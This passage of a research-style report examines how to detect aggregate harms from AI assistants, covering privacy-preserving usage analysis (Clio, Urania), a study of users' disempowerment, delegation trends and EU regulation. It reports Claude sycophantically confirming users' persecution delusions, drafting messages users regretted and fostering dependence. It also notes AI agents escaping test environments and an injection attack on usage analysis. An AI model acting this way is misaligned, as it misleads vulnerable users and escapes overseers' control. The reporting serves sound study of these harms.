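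Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it reported that outside testers could not identify any users in the pilot's data. Annamalai and colleagues reply that those testers did not consider someone who can both add conversations and read the results. They accept that attacking the real system might require adding millions of conversations, presumably because Clio analyses only a sample, but they note claims that malicious groups already operate on that scale.

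### A formal guarantee and what it costs

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Clio-like system, developed at Google, that satisfies differential privacy, so that no published result depends much on any one conversation. The system adds random noise when it places the cluster centres and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster. For a sample of conversations in each cluster, an AI model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system counts these keywords, adds more noise, and passes only the most common ones to the model that writes the cluster's description. Since that model never sees a conversation, it cannot reveal one, even if it follows its instructions badly.

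The privacy losses from these steps add up to a total ε, with a small allowance for failure. Liu and colleagues tested several settings on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the topics found by a system without privacy guarantees also appeared in Urania's results.

| Total ε | Maximum change in probability (e^ε) | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | No limit | 91% |
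| 16 | 8.9 million times | 72% |
| 13 | 440,000 times | 46% |
| 7 | 1,100 times | 27% |
| 4 | 55 times | 8% |

The ε totals leave out the small amount used to choose the keyword list. Lowering ε from 16 to 4 reduced the number of clusters from about 3,700 to 300. The setting that kept most of the topics therefore gave only a very weak formal guarantee, though the guarantee describes the worst case and actual leaks could be far smaller. It also covers one conversation at a time, so the limit on ε is ten times as high for someone who has had ten conversations. Liu and colleagues leave protection for a user's whole history to future work.

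An AI judge preferred Urania's descriptions to the ordinary ones in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons, but when it scored each description on its own, both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5. Google has nevertheless applied Urania to its own data in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which studies the requests people make when they generate and edit images.

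Both minimum cluster sizes and added noise tend to hide rare patterns. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, and analysts sample a million of them and drop clusters with fewer than 50 accounts. A pattern that makes up 0.003 per cent of conversations would appear about 30 times in the sample and be dropped, although it occurs 3,000 times a day. If one person asked an assistant 1,000 times whether her sister was angry, that pattern would be dropped too, because all the conversations come from one account.

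Aggregate harm across many users is less affected, since it usually involves common patterns. If a developer wants to know how many students the assistant has steered towards accounting, it can publish a single count with noise. With ε as low as 0.1, the noise would change that count by more than 30 only about one time in 20, which hardly matters when the count is in the hundreds of thousands. Most of Urania's losses came from having to discover the topics, and a developer that already knows what to ask can avoid those losses.

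Analysts can see some harms only by combining several attributes. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer private method, points out that earlier methods mostly release results for each attribute separately. Analysts using those methods might learn how many users were students and how many conversations recommended accounting, but not how many students were recommended accounting.

### Objections to analysing conversations

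One could object that a company should not examine these conversations at all, even with a system that never leaked. Human reviewers could read only a small fraction, but a model can rate every chat for how concerning it seems. Anthropic replies that it restricts who can use Clio and how much data it keeps, and tells users that its employees cannot read the original conversations when they use Clio to study broad patterns. Anthropic sets these rules and can change them, and the safety investigations already work differently. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed Clio's lack of support for analysis by geography as one of its protections. By October 2026, Anthropic was publishing figures for conversations in the United States. A national percentage identifies nobody, but it shows that the original limit no longer holds. The civil society experts Anthropic consulted also raised the question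 of governments obtaining the data, which internal access rules may not prevent.

Monitoring could also stop people from seeking help. Mehta warns that users may avoid asking about mental illness, domestic violence or immigration law if they fear that their questions could appear in a published analysis, even grouped with other people's. He does not measure this effect. Anthropic mainly responds by being open about what Clio does, which lets people make an informed choice but could also deter more of them. The company adds that Clio can make other monitoring less intrusive. For example, Anthropic used Clio to find that safety classifiers had been wrongly flagging job seekers who wanted help with their own CVs, and people discussing combat statistics in *Dungeons & Dragons*. Those users benefit, but this does little to reassure someone who is afraid to ask about an abusive partner.

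A developer could test whether the system deters users by showing a clear explanation of it to a random half of new users, then comparing how often each half asks about sensitive subjects. This would require analysing both groups' conversations. A survey of people who have stopped using the assistant would not, but it would depend on their willingness to explain why they stopped.

A company that has such a tool will find other uses for it. Anthropic, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says it looks at the topics Clio finds and has people and models create new training data on them, so that Claude refuses fewer reasonable requests. It says it does not use the conversations themselves for this. Many users would presumably welcome the result, and Tamkin and colleagues had disclosed that Clio could help improve the product.

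Similar analysis becomes more troubling when an employer commissions it. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) announces reports that show companies what work their staff do with Claude. According to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua, Claude produces them by grouping a sample of transcripts, and companies can let team leaders run reports on their own groups. Anthropic stresses that the reports are for planning investment, not for judging individuals or deciding whom to dismiss. But the leader of a team of five may be able to guess who did what, and she would still remember it when judging individuals. When designing Clio, Tamkin and colleagues treated as private even details that pointed to a 15-person business.

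The remaining objection is that few users have knowingly agreed to any of this. Anthropic relies on a privacy policy that allows it to analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations, which is weak consent if most people have not read it. For one study of its programming tool Claude Code in the 2026 pilot, Anthropic sampled only people who had opted in to letting it use their data to improve its models. That is closer to real consent, though agreeing to help improve a product is not quite agreeing to take part in outside research.

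Asking permission can also distort the results. Suppose 10 per cent of users opt out, and 3 per cent of their conversations concern a sensitive subject, compared with 1 per cent of everyone else's. If all users have the same number of conversations, the true share is 1.2 per cent, but a study of the remaining users would find 1 per cent. With a sample of a million conversations, that error is about ten times the sampling margin of error. OpenAI accepted this kind of risk when it excluded people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training.

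A developer could instead ask a smaller group for more specific permission. People who take part in Anthropic's AI-run interviews can read beforehand that the company may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude. They know better than most users what they are agreeing to, but people who volunteer for interviews may use Claude differently from other users.

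## What observation across users has found and what it misses

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of whether an AI assistant weakens its users' judgement. The researchers used Clio to analyse 1,499,397 conversations with Claude from a single week, 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about her situation are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

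The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might also pressure her to rank economic needs above the environment, which she would not normally do, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows a user's values or what she did next. Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could give the user false beliefs. Value judgment distortion potential means that the user hands moral judgements to the AI, and action distortion potential means that she hands over actions or decisions that depend on her values. They compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient knows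 about her illness, and who could misuse that position but may never do so.

### How models rated the conversations

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical work. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35 per cent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one from "none" to "severe" for all three kinds of potential. For reality distortion, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. The larger model also rated four conditions that might make matters worse: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

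To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. The larger model gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

The study's best-known result, that 0.076 per cent of conversations had severe reality distortion potential, depends on a much finer distinction. That is about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1 in 100 of those that passed the first screen. If the larger model wrongly rated 1 per cent of those that passed as severe, its mistakes could account for the whole figure. A check on 50 conversations is far too small to rule that out.

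There were errors in the other direction too. In a separate test, the first screen discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations that the larger model rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture rather than precise rates. They could narrow the uncertainty by having people read a few hundred of the conversations rated severe, with users' permission, and count how many deserve that rating.

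### What the ratings showed

The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer than reality distortion, but each appeared in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

The rate varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of use.

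Descriptions of clusters of similar conversations help clarify what the ratings mean. Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing with users than by inventing facts. In some conversations, it agreed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user, and treated ordinary coincidences as proof. In others, it declared a user's partner abusive or narcissistic, or wrote complete romantic messages and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Users generally asked for this help and rarely questioned it.

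The clusters for moderate or severe reliance contained 3,850 conversations, about 1 in 390 of the sample. Some of these users asked the AI whether to shower or eat first. Most had some support from other people, but about a quarter had none they could or would use.

Some conversations contained signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048 per cent, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may never tell the assistant. The figures are lower bounds only if the model raised few false alarms, which is uncertain because the researchers checked these ratings against only a handful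 of real examples.

Both the potential for disempowerment and the signs of actual harm were more common when users were vulnerable, attached to Claude, reliant on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. The rating scheme may explain part of this pattern, because the same model rated everything from the same transcript and some criteria overlap. For example, if a user tells Claude that she trusts its judgement more than her own, that is evidence both that she treats it as an authority and that she is handing over her value judgements.

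### A rising trend and approving users

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, so the releases probably do not explain all of it.

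Conversations about risky subjects became more common, but the rate of disempowerment potential also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving feedback. Better models could also have produced part of the trend by giving people less to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 40 have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about failed tasks. If better models cut the complaints to 100, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 4 to 6.7 per cent, although the number stays at 40.

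For all three kinds of potential, conversations rated moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs up from users than the average conversation. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words in ways that did not fit their values, but it stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Users who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain. However, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful assistant.

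Approval matters because developers use people's preferences to build the scoring functions that train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested one such function, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the function to select among them. The share of disempowering selections barely changed when there were more answers to select from. On these prompts, at least, the function created little incentive for a model to become more or less disempowering.

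### Multiplied harm or aggregate harm?

Most of the conversations the study counts as severe would alarm a reviewer who read them in isolation. An assistant that confirms a delusion has made a mistake, and the estimate of 76,000 conversations a day is a failure rate multiplied by the daily number of conversations. The study is therefore better evidence of individual harm on a large scale than of individually harmless outputs adding up to harm.

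In the accountancy case, if a million students received accurate advice to become accountants, the model would find no reality distortion, and its instructions exclude even bad career advice from that category. If a student asked once and then decided for herself, her conversation would get at most a mild rating for action distortion. The study could therefore find almost no problems even if 60,000 too many people trained as accountants that year.

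The study does detect accumulation within a long conversation. Drafting one romantic message is ordinary help, but it is more worrying when a user keeps returning for the next instruction and Claude drafts 50 or 100 in a row. Someone who checked each draft separately could miss this. The researchers also found users who asked for the same reassurance over 10 to 200 exchanges, and Claude often pointed out what they were doing. But if someone asked about her silent sister in 1,000 separate conversations, the study would miss the repetition because it would record each kind reply separately.

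Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, and that episodes which seem innocuous on their own can compound. Someone who acts on a distorted belief may end up in a situation that reflects the distortion, and make her next decision from there.

Because the researchers didn't follow individual people, they also could not tell how concentrated the harm was. Suppose a million people each have 200 conversations a year, and 0.076 per cent of those conversations, or 152,000, are severe. If these are scattered at random, about 141,000 people have at least one. If each affected person has 20, only 7,600 people are affected, but much more deeply. The study's rate would be the same in both cases, but better training might be the best response in the first, while finding those people and offering them help might be more urgent in the second.

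*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a later paper that cites the study, raises a related problem with checking a model before release. An assistant that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. If she follows one suggestion in ten in January and eight in ten in December, its influence has grown eightfold even if its answers haven't changed. A January test might find that each answer could do little harm, but the harm each answer could do would have changed by December.

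The study also leaves out most loss of skill. Under its definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if a person needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. This definition is reasonable, but it greatly limits what the study can find. The study classifies purely technical help as involving no distortion, and its first screen discards much of it. The programmers who learned less in Shen and Tamkin's experiment because an AI wrote their code would probably have added nothing to the totals.

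### How much people delegate

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people do with Claude, comes closer to measuring delegation. It counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little input, or only sends the result back for changes. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, learns from it or has it check their work.

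The first edition, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues), classified 43 per cent of use as automation and 57 per cent as augmentation, based on data from December 2024 and January 2025. Delegation then seemed to grow quickly. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of requests in which users handed over the whole task had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in eight months.

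The trend soon reversed. Anthropic's January 2026 report put automation at 45 per cent in November 2025, down 4 percentage points from the previous edition, and augmentation at 52 per cent, up 5. Augmentation reached 53 per cent in February 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

These figures cover only the Claude.ai website, so they do not show that people were delegating less overall. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic explains that coding was moving from the website to the API, through which other software uses Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic had reported that 77 per cent of business uses of the API were automated. But automation also fell sharply in the API data for February 2026, so the shift in coding cannot fully explain the decline.

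The main text of Anthropic's June 2026 report compares how much Claude decides for itself in different products, on a scale from 1 to 5, but gives no new overall share. Sessions in the programming tool Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more to Claude Code when doing the same kinds of work. A blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat and office products, while a blog post typically took a single prompt in Claude Code.

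Even a reliable figure for the share of conversations that are automated would not show how much work people had handed over. If the number of conversations doubled while the automated share fell from 49 to 45 per cent, the number of automated conversations would rise by 84 per cent. Researchers would also need to know how much work people were still doing themselves, which Claude's records do not include.

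The March report offers some evidence against the idea that people delegate more the longer they use an assistant. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through a task with Claude, and much less likely to hand it over completely. They may have learned that staying involved gives better results. But they may have differed from newer users from the start, and people who delegated everything and were disappointed may have left. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot observe people who stopped using Claude.

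For the June report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to a sample of their sessions. Sixty-eight per cent said they learned more with AI, and people who delegated heavily said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic warns that these are self-assessments and "do not rule out skill erosion". The warning seems right, since people can feel they are learning while losing the ability to work alone.

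### What usage logs contain

Both projects show that a developer can learn a great deal about what people ask for. But aggregate harm also depends on what happens outside the conversation, and the information missing from the logs differs for each type of harm.

| Possible harm | What researchers must measure | Whether usage logs contain it | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenized opinion | The range of views across a population, including people who do not use the assistant | Partly: they contain the assistant's answers, but not what people later believe | Similar people who use other assistants or other sources |
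| Lost skill | How well people work without the assistant | No | The same people before they used it, and similar people who never did |
| Mass delegation | The share of an institution's decisions that AI makes, and whether people can still overrule it | Partly: they contain tasks given to one company's models, but not the work people still do | Similar institutions that kept people in those jobs |
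| Overloaded institutions | Submissions received, staff time and waiting times | Partly: they contain drafts, but not whether anyone sent them | Similar institutions that receive few AI-assisted submissions |

Logs are most useful for studying influence on opinion, because they show directly how an assistant tends to respond. A developer could count how often its assistant's election answers begin with the economy, or how often it advises people to leave their partners. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude often passed judgement on people in users' lives. Counting which way those judgements went would show whether thousands of couples had effectively received the same advice.

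Users' messages don't always reflect their opinions. Someone may paste in text that an assistant wrote, or argue for a view she doesn't hold. A developer that found its users' messages becoming more alike would still need to ask people what they thought, including people who had never used its product.

Loss of skill is the hardest harm to see in usage records. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the doctors' decline showed up only in examinations done without the software. A record of how they used the software could have shown them doing well throughout.

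The data may leave out the customers that are important for studying delegation. A tax office that automated its casework, for example, would be a business customer. The disempowerment study covered only consumer conversations, and the first Economic Index also excluded businesses. Later editions include API traffic, but a count of tasks does not show whether an official could still refuse an unlawful order.

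An institution can be in serious trouble before a developer can notice. In the earlier example of an office that can handle 100 submissions a day, an increase from 95 to 99 makes the average decision take five times as long. If one developer's assistant wrote a quarter of the additional submissions, its logs would contain one more submission to that office each day. An analyst who sampled 1 per cent of conversations would see one of these about every 100 days. The office could discover the problem by looking at its own queue.

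### Following people over time

Li and colleagues define "trajectory neglect" as underestimating harms that depend on a history of use because safety work concentrates on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They argue that finding no unacceptable answer in a sample does not show that a system is safe for long-term use. They do not claim that gradual harms are worse than catastrophic ones.

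To study change over time, researchers would have to sample people instead of conversations. A random 1 per cent sample of conversations would include, on average, only one from a person who has had 100. With the same 1.5 million transcripts, researchers could follow 15,000 people through 100 conversations each. They could then see whether someone returned with the same question, sought advice on more parts of their life or stopped mentioning their friends.

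But a longer record would not establish that the assistant caused any of this. Li and colleagues point out that when a user becomes more isolated, the assistant may be contributing, or she may be using it because she is isolated, or both. They recommend measuring people's circumstances at the start and repeatedly afterward, continuing after a session ends to see whether an effect lasts. Where possible, researchers should vary one response policy or memory setting and keep everything else similar.

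They also want researchers to distinguish what the system does from what the user does and what happens to her. It is one finding that an assistant keeps agreeing, another that a user asks for more advice, and a third that she becomes less satisfied with her friends. The first two might lead to the third, but a study that measured only agreement could not show this.

Change in a user is not by itself evidence of harm. People often seek advice because they want to change, and Li and colleagues note that a good assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. Suppose a woman sends an assistant three times as many messages during her divorce as she did before. She might be growing dependent on it, or it might be helping her through a bad few months. Researchers therefore have to say beforehand which outcome would be bad and why. For example, they could test whether users became less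 able to make decisions they wanted to make unaided.

An average can hide harm to a minority. If one user in ten loses 9 points on a wellbeing scale and the other nine each gain 1 point, the average does not change. Li and colleagues recommend looking at how effects differ between people, but warn that a poorly designed subgroup analysis can produce unreliable results.

Logs also lack records of people who do not use the assistant, whereas a randomised trial can include them as a comparison group. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,400 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI over 12 sessions, or to no AI. However, *Long-term Measurements* (2026), which compares ways of collecting such data, points out that people may use a chatbot differently when they know that researchers are recording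 their conversations. Logs of ordinary use avoid much of this problem, so researchers could use each method to check the other.

Studies can use simulated users at less cost than real ones and without putting anyone at risk. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how assistants follow up on mental health disclosures, created artificial users based on chat histories donated by volunteers, then put them through invented crises. This method can show whether an assistant handles a long history well, but, as Li and colleagues say of simulations generally, it cannot show that a real person would become distressed or dependent.

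Following real people requires a much more revealing record than Clio's short descriptions of clusters. *Remembering Is Not Enough* warns that a long history may still identify someone even after obvious personal details are removed. Li and colleagues say concern about gradual harm must not be used to justify unlimited surveillance, and they call for consent, limited retention and no more data than a study needs.

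Users could look for some patterns themselves. An assistant with a memory could show a user that she had asked about her sister on 40 of the past 60 days, and let her decide whether that was a problem, without sending the count to an analyst. That might help her, but the developer would not learn how many other people were doing the same.

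## Data from outside the developer, and who can act on it

Even a developer that kept every conversation and linked each one to its author would have an incomplete record, because many people use several assistants. If a user's messages to one assistant fall from 40 a week to 10, its developer can't tell whether she relies less on AI or has switched to another assistant. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had agreed to share their chat histories, and found that 76.5 per cent of them also used another AI service more than once a month.

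Much of a developer's traffic also comes from other businesses' software. Studies of usage often exclude this traffic, as the disempowerment study did. Including it would only partly help, because the developer has the text its model produced but may not know what the other company did with it. Neumann and Singh point out that each company in such a chain generally sees only the parts it manages, and typically nobody sees them all.

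Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer may receive no records of its use. Neumann and Singh note that auditors can examine such a model directly, although the software around it may stay hidden. Openness therefore makes a model's answers easier to test but the people who receive them harder to count.

The outcomes are in a separate set of records. Universities know how many students enrolled in accounting, and planning offices know how long people wait for a decision. To detect most aggregate harms, someone has to connect those records with evidence of AI use.

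### A trial alongside the logs

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to make such a connection for loneliness and emotional dependence. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations without people reading them. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most of these users almost never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few did so in more than half of their conversations.

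A pop-up survey drew 4,076 responses, which the researchers could link to respondents' accounts. They could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. In this group, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more emotional conversations with it. Some heavy users became more emotional over time, but the researchers knew too little about their lives to tell whether the model caused the change.

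To test cause and effect, the two organisations ran a randomised trial. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or a free choice). This made nine groups, averaging 109 people each by the end. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial in full.

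Participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. But people chose how much to use it, and those who socialised less at the start tended to use it slightly more, so socialising less may be partly a cause of heavier use. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was also weak, at −0.217, so differences in use accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in that change.

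After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people assigned a voice were less lonely and less dependent than those assigned text. The largest difference was 0.11 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. But the assignment also affected time spent, which averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for time therefore weakens the random comparison, because people who type for five minutes a day may differ from those who talk for five. This may be why Li and colleagues' summary of the trial reports no significant effect of the type of chatbot or conversation.

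Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. If lonely people dropped out of one group more often than another, the remaining groups would not be comparable. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they could have missed an effect that appeared within days. Four weeks may also be too short for people's friendships to change much.

Even a perfect trial of this kind could not detect a harm that comes from the way people's choices affect one another. Suppose researchers gave 500 students the assistant that recommends accounting and another 500 nothing. Fifty of the first group would follow the advice and, in a country short of 40,000 accountants, would probably do well. The trial would show that the advice helps. The glut would appear only once everyone had the assistant, and would then hurt accountants from both groups. To measure such an effect, researchers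 have to compare whole towns, schools or job markets.

### Donated histories, panels and staggered releases

People can also give researchers their own records, so the research doesn't depend on what the developer chooses to study. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a website where people donated chat histories they had obtained from OpenAI under European data protection law, then answered a survey. Sehgal and colleagues also included data on outcomes, by linking the ChatGPT histories of 408 people to records from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026, including whether the workers got paid.

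ChatGPT had helped with only 1 per cent of the submissions, and the share had not detectably grown over more than three years. Five per cent of the workers produced 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. Researchers approved 99.6 per cent of the assisted submissions for payment, almost the same share as for unassisted ones. In studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI, researchers had made a payment decision on 60 assisted submissions, and they paid for all of them. Neither company could have found this from its own data, because OpenAI had the chats and Prolific had the payment records.

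The low overall rate is evidence against the idea that AI text quickly overwhelms every channel once writing takes little effort, although the rate doesn't include help from other assistants. A survey would have been a poor substitute for the donors' data. Only 11 per cent of a broader sample of Prolific workers said they had ever used AI on a study, while 68 per cent of the donors had done so. Part of the gap is due to the donors all being regular ChatGPT users.

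Donors may be unusual in other ways. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of users of the companion service Character.AI, found that people who interacted more intensely and people with higher wellbeing were both less likely to donate their chats. The researchers adjusted for this with a statistical model of who donates, but such models depend on assumptions about people whose chats nobody has seen. The underrepresentation of heavy users matters a great deal if, as Phang and colleagues found, a few people account for most emotional use.

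A population panel avoids some of this bias by recruiting people at random, whether or not they use AI, and questioning them repeatedly. The Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel recruits members by post from randomly chosen addresses. In early 2025, 34 per cent of the 5,123 members surveyed said they had used ChatGPT. Researchers could follow the same people for years and compare the opinions of those who start using an assistant with the opinions of similar people who do not. They could also measure the range of views in the whole population.

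A staggered release can show the effect on an institution. Suppose a developer launches a tool for drafting planning objections in 20 towns in January and in 20 similar towns in July. By June, the average wait for a decision has risen from 30 to 42 days in the first group, and from 31 to 35 in the second. The estimated effect of the tool is

(42 − 30) − (35 − 31) = 8 days.

This assumes that waits would otherwise have changed equally in both groups, and that people in the later towns weren't already using a rival's tool.

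Companies often release features to some users and not others for their own reasons, as Freelancer.com did with the AI tool that Cui and colleagues studied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections and more emphasis on learning. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with people who have just turned 18, although other things change at that age too. A developer that planned its releases to allow such comparisons could learn much more from them with little extra effort.

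### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk seems to fit aggregate harm. Such a risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or "society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the models. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce these risks and report serious incidents.

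The term "high-impact capabilities" narrows the definition considerably, because in the Act it covers only abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Almost any assistant can draft a planning objection or recommend accounting, so the harm from millions of these answers is arguably not specific to the most advanced models.

The Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers strategic attempts to distort the beliefs of large populations, but it doesn't clearly cover an unintended bias across millions of answers that each seem balanced. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks,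 which could include homogenized opinion or overloaded courts, but whether to include these is largely up to each developer.

The Commission gained powers to enforce these duties in August 2026. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission first asked the largest companies how they use outside testers and how they monitor models after release. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said that requests for information are always the first step and that formal investigations could follow. If the Commission sometimes learns about escaped agents from the press, it is unlikely to notice a gradual narrowing of opinion unless it collects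 its own data.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues say that the AI Act and similar frameworks mainly address individual harms and particular uses, and have only limited tools for assessing effects on institutions. Their comparison leaves out the Digital Services Act, which comes closer to covering those effects. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, including negative effects on elections, public debate, media pluralism and wellbeing. All of these effects can build up from pieces of content that are each lawful.

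On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation was based on 159.1 million European users of ChatGPT's search function alone. It is unsettled whether the duties also cover ordinary chats that don't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess.

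The designation also lets approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, and gives other researchers a right to whatever data is public on the service. The right to public data is probably less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, because most chatbot conversations are private. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe how the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the right to request internal data to investigate whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites. Such a reduction would be close to a pure case of aggregate harm, since each summary can be accurate and useful while news publishers lose the readers who pay for reporting.

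Companies have some freedom to decide what their risk assessments cover. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the social network X produced three yearly reports without assessing the risks of its built-in chatbot, Grok. The European Commission's investigation of Grok was still open in December 2026.

Outside auditors check the assessments every year, though their reports have gaps too. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating. Several companies had also changed how they score risks, which makes trends hard to follow. But auditors sometimes disagree with the companies that pay them. One rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

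The Commission has enforced this law more forcefully than the AI Act. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* puts its fines under the law at €870 million by the end of August 2026, including €550 million for AliExpress over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods. An inspector could find fault with each of those products individually, so the case gives little indication of how the Commission would prove that lawful answers had together damaged public debate.

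### Lessons from medicines and the environment

For decades, regulators have monitored medicines after approval, because the trials before it are too small to reveal every danger. A trial of 3,000 people has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000, but only a 26 per cent chance if the side effect affects 1 in 10,000. Companies must report suspected reactions to drugs already on sale, and doctors and patients can report them too.

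Reports work best for unusual injuries. Suppose a drug raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1 to 1.5 per cent. A doctor with 20 patients on the drug would expect 0.3 heart attacks a year instead of 0.2 and could not notice the difference. Among a million patients, though, there would be 5,000 more heart attacks a year. To find such patterns, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a network called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the FDA's analyses on them and return mostly summary results.

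A similar network could help with AI. Developers could count how many planning objections their assistants drafted for each district every month, and planning offices could supply their waiting times. An independent body could compare the two without collecting anyone's conversations. The network would still miss objections drafted with open-weight models, and someone would need legal authority to make developers take part. Drug regulators have that kind of authority over drug companies, and can also change a drug's label, order new studies or withdraw approval.

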